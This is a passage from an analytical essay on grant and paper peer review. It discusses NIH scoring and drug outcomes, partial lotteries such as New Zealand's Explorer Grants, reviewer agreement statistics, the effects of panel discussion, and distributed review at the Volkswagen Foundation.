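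In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat asked what the lowest-ranked funded grants had contributed to medicine. As Clancy explains, they used review scores to identify the 40% of grants from 1980 to 2007 that a smaller NIH would not have funded. They then checked whether the patents on 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 were linked to these "at-risk" grants. According to Particle.news' *Science Study Links Over Half of New Drugs to NIH Research*, 59.4% of the drugs had patents that cited NIH-funded work, and 51.4% had patents that cited work from at-risk grants. Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH* lists the leukaemia drug Gleevec and the HIV drug Truvada among the drugs that drew on work from at-risk grants.

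The 51.4% figure is a striking argument against cutting the budget but weak evidence about the ranking, because one drug's patents can cite many papers. Suppose scores had no connection with usefulness, so that any cited paper had a 40% chance of coming from an at-risk grant. If a drug's patents cited four independent NIH-funded papers, the chance that at least one came from an at-risk grant would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. In the study, 87% of the drugs linked to NIH research were also linked to at-risk grants (51.4 / 59.4).

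The direct links are more informative. Patents on about 40 of the drugs (7.1%) acknowledged NIH support, and for about 14 (2.5%) that support included an at-risk grant. So the lowest-ranked 40% of grants contributed to about 35% of these drugs, close to what we'd expect if the ranking had no bearing on which grants lead to drugs. With only 40 drugs, though, chance could easily hide a moderate advantage for the better-scored grants. The researchers also left out vaccines and biologics (drugs made from living cells), and a patent can cite a paper that the drug didn't depend on.

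### Exceptions made by NIH staff

Even under the old system, NIH staff sometimes funded grants that the ranking would have excluded, for instance after an appeal. The clearest cases are the roughly 1,400 grants, 1% of Li and Agha's sample, that had percentile scores worse than 50. These grants did better than expected from their scores, and those with worse scores tended to receive more citations.

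Li and Agha read this as a sign that programme officers, the staff who manage each institute's grants, can spot the few applications that a panel has undervalued. That is plausible because programme officers can read the critiques and attend the panel's meeting, and they may know that an applicant can easily fix the weakness that lowered the score.

But the grants may have done well even if staff judged the science no better than the panel did. Staff chose a tiny number from a very large pool and may have favoured urgent or popular topics, which attract citations anyway. Changes that institutes negotiate after the review may also have improved some projects.

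Beating the forecast for a very bad score is also a low standard. Each exception used money that could have gone to the next application in the ranking. A grant with a score of 60 could do much better than expected and still produce less than the displaced application at 16 would have. Testing the staff's judgment would require comparing the exceptions with the applications they displaced, but Li and Agha's data contain only funded grants.

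This question matters more now that the NIH has made funding out of order routine. Under the strategy that replaced paylines, which the NIH announced in November 2025 and still follows, institutes also consider the applicant's career stage, the geographic spread of funding and how much money each investigator already has. At the August webinar, officials argued that the strategy makes fuller use of peer review, because an average score discards most of what reviewers write. They added that institutes without paylines had worked in a similar way for years. Volkow said her institute funded out of order because many of the best-scored applications proposed to continue work it had already funded for years, and because panels were wary of risky ideas. Her staff sometimes argue against funding an application with a first-percentile score.

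The proposed labels would give staff even more discretion. Mondaq's *End Of The Score?* (2026) explains that "most competitive" would cover the top 25% of scores and "competitive" the next 25%. With a success rate of 13%, as in fiscal year 2025, the NIH could fund only about half of the "most competitive" applications, and staff would have to choose among them without knowing how the panel had ranked them. The article warns that applicants would find it harder to see how their work compared, and that decisions might look political.

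DrugMonkey suspects that something close to this happened in fiscal year 2026. He looked up which applications from one of his panels had received funding and found very few, although he remembered many more with single-digit percentiles and enthusiastic reviews.

If funders followed the ranking less strictly, it could in principle be easier for researchers to test, because panels would still produce scores and the funded grants would cover a wider range of them. But staff would have picked each grant for their own reasons, so an analyst would face the same uncertainty as with Li and Agha's 1%, whereas picking grants at random would remove that uncertainty.

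### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers screen out weak proposals and the funder picks some or all of the winners at random from the rest. The argument for it starts from the finding that reviewers recognise strong proposals but rank them poorly against each other. If the choice between the 9th and the 14th percentile is close to arbitrary, a lottery makes that open. It also prevents reviewers' prejudices from deciding close cases, and it may encourage applicants with unusual ideas, because they only need to pass the screen.

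How many citations a lottery loses depends on where the draw begins. The funder in the earlier example, who could pay for one application in ten, lost about 13% of citations by drawing every winner from the top 20 percentiles. If the funder instead takes the best five in every hundred outright and draws the other five from the next fifteen, the loss is about 7%. This mixed design keeps much of the scores' value because they are most informative at the top.

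The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by partial lottery since 2013. The grants are worth NZ$150,000 each and fund research that might transform its field. Reviewers see anonymous proposals and decide only whether each one is potentially transformative and workable. The council then draws the winners at random from those that pass.

Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed people who had applied for Explorer Grants. Of the 325 invited, 126 replied. Among them, 63% thought a lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% did not. For other kinds of grant, 40% were in favour and 37% against. Past winners were more favourable than losers. Most applicants also said that the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their proposals, although supporters hope lotteries will save applicants time.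 The survey did not test whether the lottery funded better research.

Later schemes leave different amounts to chance. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation let a jury choose some projects in Experiment!, its programme for daring ideas, and drew others by lot. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its panels can't separate proposals at the funding line, so it keeps nearly all of the ranking. In 2022 the British Academy began drawing the winners of its small research grants by lot from all the applications that met its standard.

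Comparing the winners and losers of a draw would measure the effect of the money. To find out whether reviewers can predict impact, a funder would have to run Lindner and Nakamura's test, drawing the winners at random from proposals that reviewers had already scored. The Explorer Grants can't provide this test because their reviewers don't rank the proposals that pass. If the true correlation between scores and impact were 0.09, about what the NIH studies found, a funder would need nearly 1,000 awards for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. A scheme that makes 30 awards a year would take more than three decades to reach that number.

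Another objection to lotteries, besides the loss of citations, is that the screen also needs a cut-off. Proposals just below it may be as good as those just above, so some of the arbitrariness moves to the screen instead of disappearing. Lotteries may also give researchers less reason to improve a proposal once it is good enough to pass, and tempt them to submit more proposals.

Artificial intelligence has given supporters of lotteries a new argument. In a preprint, *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, Bulla and Mikula (2026) report that only about 5% of recent proposals for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships scored below the quality threshold of 70%, down from about 20% in previous years. The change coincided with the rapid spread of large language models. Bulla and Mikula argue that applicants can now produce a polished proposal whatever the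 quality of the science, and that scores have bunched together so closely that funding decisions already resemble a lottery. They recommend that funders stop making fine distinctions in rank and consider alternatives such as lotteries.

The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since reviewers may have become more generous or the mix of applicants may have changed. If they are right, their evidence also weakens the case for a lottery. A partial lottery depends on reviewers removing the weak proposals first, and a threshold that 95% of applicants pass removes very few. If good writing now hides weak science, a funder who draws at random from everyone above that threshold will fund more of it than before.

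## How often reviewers of the same proposal agree

A partial lottery only works if reviewers agree about which proposals to screen out, and a ranking requires them to agree about much more. Researchers measure agreement by having several reviewers score the same proposal independently. They usually report the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals rather than between the reviewers. At 0, two scores for the same proposal are no more alike than scores for two different proposals, and at 1, all reviewers of a proposal give it the same score.

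### Forty-three reviewers and 25 applications

The best-known estimate of agreement between reviewers is zero. It comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), which recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications that the NIH had funded, some on the first attempt and others after a revision. The reviewers followed the agency's instructions, wrote critiques and gave 83 scores, about three per application, as in a real review.

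According to The Incidental Economist's *Why the Medical Research Grant System Could Be Costing Us Great Ideas*, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more similar than scores for different applications. Applications that the NIH had funded on the first try also scored no better than those that had needed a second.

Reviewers' written critiques disagreed too, so differences in how they used the scoring scale explain only part of the disagreement. The researchers explain in Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. Five weaknesses might mean a 3 to one reviewer and a 5 to another. Pier and colleagues concluded that an application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

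The experiment included no applications that the NIH had permanently rejected, so it couldn't show whether reviewers recognise weak ones. It used scores given before the panel discussion. According to slides by Carnes and Pier (2017), *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, discussion made members of the same panel agree much more but did not bring different panels closer together. The researchers also did not compare the scores with what the projects later produced.

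### Second opinions at other funders

An older experiment did include rejected proposals. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) took 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had already decided on and sent them to new reviewers. Harnad, a critic of the study, gives the design: 25 funded and 25 rejected proposals from each of three fields, which were chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The new reviewers would have reversed roughly a quarter of the decisions. (Organisers of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later ran a similar test on papers.)

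Since the NSF had funded half of the sample, tossing a coin would have reversed half of the decisions. A reversal rate of a quarter is therefore midway between complete agreement and chance. The figure is approximate, and Harnad complains that the published report left out crucial details, so he had to guess some of them.

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) estimated how much luck mattered at Australia's main medical funder. They repeatedly drew random samples of the scores that panel members had given to 2,705 proposals, to simulate panels with slightly different members. Across the simulated rounds, 9% of the proposals won funding every time, 29% sometimes did, and 61% never did. Of the 620 proposals that the funder had actually supported, 59% missed out on funding in some of the simulated rounds.

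A proposal that lost in only one simulated round out of a hundred would still count as "sometimes" funded, so the 59% doesn't mean that most winners were lucky. But the method only reshuffles the opinions of people who sat on the same panel, and a completely different panel might have disagreed with them more. The 61% is the most secure finding, since it suggests that panels consistently reject a large group of proposals.

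Stephen Cole, in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, argued that equally competent reviewers disagree because scientists at the frontier of any field have not yet settled which ideas are good, not because the review system is faulty. If he is right, training reviewers or rewriting their instructions won't help much. Recent evidence is consistent with this. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and tested whether agreement depended on factors such as reviewers' experience and expertise, the research area and how similar the reviewers were. Several factors had a statistically significant effect, but most of the effects were small.

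### What averaging several reviewers gains

For journals, the standard summary is *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010). It combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found that agreement between referees averaged 0.34 by intraclass correlation and 0.17 by Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If two referees each recommended half of the manuscripts, they would agree on 50% by chance and on about 59% with a kappa of 0.17.

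Larger studies and those that described their rating scale found less agreement, so Bornmann and colleagues considered the studies that reported high agreement less credible. Giving large studies more weight puts the average agreement at 0.23.

An intraclass correlation of 0.34 describes a single reviewer, but funders and editors usually have several. Averaging their scores helps because one reviewer's harshness or oversight tends to cancel another's. Suppose that the variation in single scores adds up to 1, with 0.34 coming from the proposals and 0.66 from the reviewers. Averaging three reviewers leaves the first part alone and divides the second by three, to 0.22. The proposals now account for 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.22), or about 0.61 of the variation. In general, if one reviewer has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of

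R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With *r* = 0.34 and *k* = 3, this is 1.02 / 1.68, which again gives 0.61. The gains shrink as reviewers are added. A fourth reviewer raises the reliability from 0.61 to 0.67, and it takes ten to reach 0.84. In 2008 an NIH working group recommended "optimally 4 or more" reviewers for each application, according to *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*.

R is also the correlation we'd expect between the average scores of two separate groups of reviewers, so we can use it to estimate how often a second group would overturn the first group's decisions. If scores follow a bell curve and R is 0.61, a second group would reverse about 29% of decisions when the funder supports half of the proposals, close to what Cole, Cole and Simon found at the NSF. With the same reliability, the second group would choose only about four in ten of the first group's winners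 when the funder supports one proposal in ten.

Reliability also limits predictive validity. Imagine that a proposal's score is its merit, meaning the average that an unlimited number of reviewers would give it, plus random error. Random error can't predict citations, so

correlation of score with citations = correlation of merit with citations × √R

The correlation of merit with citations can't be more than 1, so the correlation of the score with citations can't be more than √R, where R is the score's reliability. For three reviewers with a combined reliability of 0.61, the maximum is about 0.78.

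The measured validity is far below that. Among funded NIH grants, the correlation between scores and citations was about 0.09. The 0.61 covers all applications, though, so the fair comparison is with the estimates for the same group, which were roughly 0.16 or 0.4, depending on the assumptions. Dividing these by 0.78 gives the correlations that perfectly reliable scores would achieve, 0.21 and 0.51. Adding enough reviewers to average out their random errors would therefore improve the predictions only modestly.

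The rest of the gap has other causes. Reviewers may agree about qualities that don't lead to citations, and citations depend partly on luck. If half of the variation in citations came from unforeseeable events, the ceiling would drop from 0.78 to 0.55.

### Agreement among strong proposals

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) argue in *When zero may not be zero* that Pier and colleagues' zero is what we should expect from a sample of only strong proposals. This is another case of range restriction, because the differences between excellent proposals are small but reviewers disagree about them as much as about any others. The paper was a reply to writers who had cited the zero as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

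Erosheva and colleagues tested this on the preliminary scores of 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities. The reliability of one reviewer was 0.34, the same as the journal average, and that of three was 0.61. For 72 applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences reviewed, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. They then ranked the applications by average score. When they kept only the best applications, the estimated reliability fell to zero at both organisations once they kept less than about 70%. When they kept only the weakest, it fell to zero below about 45%, which suggests that reviewers separate bad proposals more easily than good ones.

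With only two or three reviewers per proposal, the estimate of how much proposals truly differ can also easily be zero by chance, even when the proposals do differ. The usual method takes the variation between proposals' average scores, subtracts the variation that reviewers' disagreement alone would produce, and replaces negative results with zero.

The demonstration probably overstates the effect. Erosheva and colleagues used the same scores to pick the best applications and to measure agreement. An application can get into the top group because all three of its reviewers happened to be generous. Selecting this way makes the applications' average scores more similar but leaves the disagreement among each application's reviewers. In Pier and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, new reviewers scored applications that the NIH had already picked using earlier scores.

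The applications in Pier and colleagues' study came from about the top 18%. If scores follow a bell curve and the NIH's selection was only as reliable as an average of three reviewers, one new reviewer should have a reliability of about 0.21 within that group. If the NIH had selected the best 18% perfectly, the figure would be about 0.10. Studying only top applications can therefore explain a large fall from 0.34, but not a fall to zero. However, the study's 83 scores are too few to tell 0.10 from 0, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.14.

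In a larger experiment, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) sent 48 R01 proposals to 412 scientists, so that each proposal received about 26 reviews (*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*). The NIH had funded half of the proposals on first submission. It had rejected the other half and funded them only after revision, and the reviewers saw the original, rejected versions.

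For overall impact, the combined scores of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for a single reviewer. It would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Reviewers agreed even less in the words they used, and at least 86 critiques would be needed to reach 0.5, although this analysis only counted words from categories such as praise and negation.

Reviewers agreed most about the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect that this is because reviewers can count an applicant's papers and earlier grants, a shortcut that they note can be reliable without being valid. Reviewers agreed least about the significance of the research, where it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. This is a problem for forecasting, because significance is the criterion closest to future influence.

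Forscher and colleagues' figure is low even though their proposals varied more in quality than Pier and colleagues' did. Volunteers in an experiment may read less carefully than real panel members, who have to defend their scores in a meeting. The NIH figure of 0.34 may be slightly too high because Erosheva and colleagues' model does not account for which panel reviewed an application, so it would count the difference between a harsh panel and a lenient one as a difference in quality.

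The table also includes two results that Erosheva and colleagues list, from Australia and Austria. The Austrian Science Fund figure comes from Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*. The last two columns follow from the formulas above.

| Work reviewed | One reviewer | Average of three | Ceiling on validity |
|---|---|---|---|
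| Biological sciences institute, 72 applications | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| NIH, 2,076 applications of all qualities | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Journals, 48 studies | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Austrian Science Fund, 8,329 proposals | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Australian Research Council, best 78% of proposals | 0.15–0.17 | 0.35–0.38 | 0.59–0.62 |
| NIH, 48 proposals, half initially rejected | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
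| NIH, 25 funded applications | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A few studies report much more agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework* found that experts on these European fellowships generally agreed very closely, perhaps partly because the proposals were so good. But similar scores don't guarantee high reliability. If nearly every proposal receives between 85 and 95 points, two reviewers will rarely be far apart, even if they rank the proposals in opposite orders.

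Erosheva and colleagues' reply refutes the claim that review is completely arbitrary. Across all applications, three reviewers agree well enough to separate most of the weak from most of the strong. But the reply doesn't show that reviewers can choose reliably among strong applications, which is the choice a funder with little money has to make. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the best ones. Some of that gap arises because reviewers call few applications fundable, so they will often agree on rejection by chance.

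Erosheva and colleagues argue that reviewers might make finer distinctions among the strongest applications if they were asked to compare only those, directly with each other. The NIH tells reviewers to score each application against the whole range of possible applications, so they may concentrate on separating the bad from the good. The argument is plausible, but these data don't test it, and funders have to use the current scores until the task changes.

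Li and Agha found that scores predict citations among funded grants, which can happen even when reviewers agree very little. By the square-root rule, a correlation of 0.09 requires a reliability of only 0.09², or about 0.008. Their finding does rule out a reliability of exactly zero, at least for the final scores that panels give after discussion.

### Applicants and a panel judge the same proposals

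If the formula is right, a funder can get more reliable scores by using many more reviewers. In *distributed peer review*, it finds them by having applicants review each other's proposals. Astronomers have used the method to allocate telescope time. In 2024 the Volkswagen Foundation tried it alongside its usual panel in Open Up, a programme for new research in the humanities and social sciences. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (Social Science Space, 2025) gives an early account, and *Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results.

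The foundation received 140 proposals and put them all through both processes. In one, 323 applicants and co-applicants each reviewed four or five proposals anonymously, so each proposal got about ten reviews. The foundation dropped the highest and lowest score for each proposal and averaged the rest. In the other, staff narrowed the proposals to 70, two members of an eight-person panel reviewed each of those, and the panel met to discuss 42 of them.

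The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven, but only three were on both lists. Random choices would have overlapped by about 0.8 proposals on average, and by three or more only about 3% of the time, so the two groups agreed more than chance would predict. Most of that agreement came from the early rejections. Nine of the applicants' ten choices survived the staff's cut, when chance would predict five. The panel then picked three of those nine, while drawing eleven winners at random from the 70 remaining proposals would have included between one and two of them on average. The Volkswagen Foundation describes the result as a "high level of agreement" because eight of the applicants' ten choices reached the panel's final discussion, but that description fits only the early rejections, not the final selection.

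The applicants might also have picked different winners with a different set of reviews. Butters and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the applicants' reviews and recalculated the winners. On average, 5.5 of the original ten won again. No proposal won every time, and 74% won at least once. Differences between proposals accounted for 8.9% of the variation in scores, and differences in reviewers' harshness for 20%. Most of the rest was disagreement about particular proposals, which adjusting for harshness can't remove. Eliminating the differences in harshness entirely would raise the proposals' share only to about 11%. By the averaging formula, if one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.089, the average of ten has a reliability of about 0.49, lower than that of three reviewers in the NIH data.

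Dropping the highest and lowest scores raised the proposals' share to 19%. This isn't good evidence that the remaining reviewers judged better, because dropping those scores reduces disagreement whether or not they were wrong.

Distributed review took about six weeks, compared with 13 to 14 for the panel. It required 1,763 hours of reviewing, while the whole panel process took 279 hours, including the staff's shortlisting and the meeting. But a typical applicant spent only four hours on reviews, compared with about ten for a typical panel member.

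Applicants who review each other's proposals may mark down their rivals. A few gave scores well below everyone else's. Dropping the extreme scores removed most of these, but Butters and colleagues couldn't rule out subtler tactics. A funder can discourage this by splitting applicants into groups that compete separately and review only other groups' proposals. The foundation didn't do so because its proposals were too varied for smaller groups to supply suitable reviewers.

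Reviewers also couldn't question each other as a panel can, and staff couldn't remind them what the programme was for. About three-quarters of applicants had expected the process to find suitable reviewers, but only 51% of those who answered a later survey rated the expertise behind the reviews they received as good. They had no panel comments to compare these reviews with, because the foundation doesn't normally share them.

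None of this shows which group chose better, and the projects are too recent to have produced results. The foundation funded both sets of winners, so researchers will eventually be able to compare the seven projects that only the applicants chose with the eight that only the panel chose. With just fifteen projects, that comparison could detect only a very large difference.

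## What discussion and averaging do to reviewers' scores

The Volkswagen Foundation's applicants reviewed each other's proposals without meeting, but members of an NIH panel can question a colleague's score and change their own, so a panel meeting is the part of peer review that most resembles a debate. A meeting can make reviewers agree more without making them more accurate. Suppose three reviewers score a proposal 2, 3 and 7, then all settle on 4 after talking. They now agree, but their average was already 4, so it predicts the proposal's impact no better than before. The meeting improves the prediction only if it moves the average in the right direction, for instance because the reviewer who gave the 7 points out a flaw that the other two had missed.

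### The same applications in several panels

Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio (2007), in *Examining the value added by committee discussion in the review of applications*, studied committees that awarded research fellowships. Two members scored each proposal in advance using a detailed guide and presented it at the meeting, and then the whole committee scored it. The researchers compared the scores from before and after the meeting, asked reviewers for feedback, and concluded that discussion made the process no fairer or more effective than the advance scores alone.

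Testing whether discussion makes scores more reliable requires at least two panels that judge the same proposals. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that reviewed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) reports that discussion did not improve the reliability of the scores.

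Pier and colleagues ran a larger test in the same project that later produced the estimate of zero agreement between NIH reviewers. They recruited 42 scientists with NIH grants, divided them into four panels and gave the panels cancer research applications from a pool of 25. The panels followed the NIH's procedure, with three reviewers assigned to each application, and discussed only the better-scored half. In a survey afterwards, 78% of respondents called the meeting very similar or identical to a real one.

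Discussion brought scores within each panel closer together. The highest and lowest of the three reviewers' scores for an application were on average about 1.9 points apart on the nine-point scale before the meeting and about 0.9 points apart afterwards. The table gives this change in agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is less agreement than chance would produce.

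| Scores | Within a panel | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before the meeting | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

The 0.23 in the first row is almost exactly what the averaging formula gives for three reviewers who each have a reliability of 0.09. Agreement between panels fell after discussion, whereas it would have stayed at about 0.23 if the reviewers in each panel had only moved towards their own average. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points.

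Some of that growth probably comes from how panels choose what to discuss. Every application that a panel discussed had a preliminary average between 2.0 and 3.3, because the panel had dropped the rest, but the final averages had no such limit and ran from 1.7 to 5.0. The first row of the table also appears to cover all 25 applications, while the other rows can cover only those that reached discussion, on which reviewers agree less anyway. The experiment is therefore good evidence that discussion did not bring the panels' scores closer together, but weak evidence that it moved them further apart.

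Panel members' scores agree partly because of the rules. After the discussion, the three assigned reviewers announce their final scores aloud, and the other members are expected to score within that range or declare that they are going outside it.

Pier and colleagues also recorded the meetings and found 71 moments, about half an hour in all, when members discussed what a score ought to mean. In one panel, the three reviewers of an application that the researchers call "Molloy" each announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious problems, and all three changed to 5. The panel's final score was 50. Another panel, whose reviewers had started from the same average of 3.0, gave a final score of 30. The first panel's reviewers moved from 4 to 5 only because they had changed their view of what a 4 meant. Nobody had said anything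 new about the research, yet the move added about ten points to the final score.

In a survey of grant reviewers reported by the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), 32% thought the chair of their most recent panel had been ineffective at tasks such as managing bias and the discussion.

None of these three studies tested whether discussion makes scores more accurate. Two panels' scores can move apart because one panel has found a real flaw, and then the panel that moved further would be the better forecaster. To test that, researchers would have to compare how well scores from before and after the meeting predict what the projects produced.

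### When reviewers see each other's scores

In a meeting it is hard to tell what changed a reviewer's mind, because members hear each other's arguments and scores together and may also defer to a senior colleague. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues isolated the effect of the scores. They recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools to review 47 short proposals for using computation to solve health problems. The reviewers worked online and anonymously, and each proposal received about nine reviews.

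After a reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), the researchers showed them a made-up range of scores, such as 2–5, presented as coming from other reviewers. The whole range was either above or below the reviewer's own score. The reviewer could then revise their score. A control group saw only their own scores again.

Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of the reviews where they saw other scores, and in none of the 30 control reviews. In all but one case they moved towards the scores they had seen, and 87% of the changes were by one point. It made no difference whether the other scores supposedly came from fellow life scientists or from data scientists.

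Small changes in scores can still decide who wins. The researchers calculated that only two of six winning proposals would have kept their awards if the revised scores had been used instead of the original ones. This turnover reflected nothing about the proposals, since the other reviewers' scores were invented.

Whether criticism moved scores more than praise depended on the reviewer's initial score. Reviewers who had given a middling score, from 3 to 6, revised it 50% of the time when others' scores were lower and 48% of the time when they were higher. Those who had given a very good score lowered it 64% of the time, but those who had given a very bad score raised it only 24% of the time.

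This asymmetry works against proposals that divide reviewers. Suppose one reviewer gives a proposal an 8 and another gives it a 2, for an average of 5, and each then learns that others disagree. If 64% of such 8s fall by a point and 24% of such 2s rise by a point, the expected average drops to 4.8. A proposal with two 5s would stay at 5 on average, because middling scores move up and down about equally. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that this could lead a committee to fund safe projects even if all its members like risky research.

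The reviewers may have had good reason to behave like this, though. A very low score often rests on one specific problem, which remains even if other reviewers liked the proposal. A reviewer who gave an 8 and then sees several low scores has reason to suspect that they missed something. This caution is sensible when reviewers are checking a proposal for serious errors, but it does more harm when they are looking for proposals that could have exceptional results, because a few big successes account for much of the total impact.

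*When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2020) combined two such experiments, with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. Evaluators who saw other people's scores focused more on a proposal's weaknesses than its strengths. According to the summary quoted by the blogger Roberto, negative information influenced evaluators more than positive information of similar size. Evaluators who saw scores equal to or higher than their own wrote shorter comments that were more about their own confidence or consistency with the others than about the proposal. All six researchers on the first paper also worked on this one, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

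Women revised their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most cited tenth of reviewers revised theirs about 24 percentage points less often than the rest. The most cited reviewers had no obvious reason to be so confident, because their original scores were no closer than anyone else's to the average of a proposal's other reviewers. If a panel behaves the same way, its discussion will shift the result towards the opinions of its most cited members, whether or not they are better judges.

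These experiments show how experts respond when they know that reviewers disagree but not why. A reviewer who saw "2–5" could not tell a good objection from a poor one.

### Authors' rebuttals at ICML 2023

At machine-learning conferences, reviewers can change their scores after reading the authors' arguments in reply. Researchers can therefore compare the scores from before and after those arguments with the citations the papers later received.

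Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) compared review scores with citations at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a side result of *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, a study of how authors rank their own papers. For each author with several accepted papers, they compared how many citations the highest-scored and lowest-scored papers received over 16 months. They did this with scores from before the rebuttal and again with scores from after it, and repeated the comparison for rejected papers.

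| Papers | Scores used | Highest-scored | Lowest-scored | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Before rebuttal | 23.6 | 18.2 | 0.30 |
| Accepted | After rebuttal | 25.6 | 17.6 | 0.13 |
| Rejected | Before rebuttal | 10.0 | 8.7 | 0.49 |
| Rejected | After rebuttal | 10.0 | 9.2 | 0.65 |

None of the four gaps has a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if scores and citations were unrelated. For accepted papers, the gap grew from 5.4 to 7.9 citations after the rebuttal, as we'd expect if the argument had made reviewers more accurate. For rejected papers, it shrank from 1.3 to 0.8. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

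These averages are sensitive to single papers. The most cited paper in the data, with 979 citations, was among its authors' lowest-scored papers both before and after the rebuttal. If each of the 280 authors with several accepted papers contributed one paper to the lowest-scored group, that paper alone added about 3.5 citations to the group's average. Without it, the gap for accepted papers would be about 9 citations before the rebuttal and 11 after it. Reviewers would look much better, but the improvement from the rebuttal would be about the same.

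The comparison also leaves out what may be the most important effect of a rebuttal, getting a paper accepted that reviewers would otherwise have rejected. Su and colleagues compared accepted papers only with other accepted papers, so their figures can't show whether papers accepted because of a rebuttal deserved to be.

### What an average leaves out

Most funders average reviewers' scores. A simple mean doesn't directly penalize disagreement, since scores of 9, 9 and 3 have the same mean as three 7s, but it also gives no extra credit for strong support. If 9 is the best possible score, a 3 from one of three reviewers limits the average to 7, even if the other two think the proposal is the best they have ever read. When the payline is strict, a proposal can be funded only if no reviewer dislikes it.

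Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked in *Choose Your Moments* whether scientists would choose that rule for themselves. They showed sets of four real project summaries to 313 biomedical researchers, all of whom had held NIH grants, and asked them to rank the projects in each set for funding. Each summary came with thirty invented review scores, their average and their spread. Carson and colleagues assigned the scores at random, so they could measure how much weight participants gave to the average and how much to the variance, which reflects how widely the scores differ.

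Participants cared mostly about a project's average score but preferred some disagreement. An average one standard deviation better raised a project's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%, while a variance one standard deviation higher raised it by 1.8 percentage points. They would accept an average 0.1 points worse in exchange for one more unit of variance. For example, the NIH's method ranks a project with an average of 6.5 (9 is best here) and a variance of 2.3 above one with an average of 6.3 and a variance of 9.5. Participants would prefer the second, because its 7.2 extra units of variance are worth about 0.7 points to them, which outweighs its 0.2-point lower average.

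Participants' preference for disagreement was stronger for projects close to their own research and almost absent for distant ones. They did not favour projects whose scores split into two opposing groups. They also gave good and bad scores similar weight, so replacing a 5 with a 1 hurt a project about as much as replacing it with a 9 helped. This differs from what Lane and colleagues found, perhaps because Carson and colleagues' participants were weighing other people's scores and had no judgment of their own to defend. Carson and colleagues cite a study of actual funding decisions by Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in which a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%, even when the other reviews were very good.

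Tight budgets reduced scientists' preference for projects with divided scores. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists each chose four projects to fund and then had to drop one, and they tended to drop a project with more divided scores. When they could add a project instead, how much the scores varied made little difference.

Carson and colleagues then applied the preferences to four sets of scores, including those from the experiment with 25 NIH applications. The preferences would have changed between 4 and 6% of funding decisions, or about 10% when they came from the participants who knew the field best.

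These results describe what scientists want to fund, and not which projects succeed. Fewer than one in ten of the researchers invited took part, and their choices cost them nothing. Carson and colleagues would have liked to test whether divided proposals lead to more important discoveries, but write that the NIH has not given researchers access to individual reviewers' scores. (Erosheva and colleagues did analyse such scores, but only to study agreement.)

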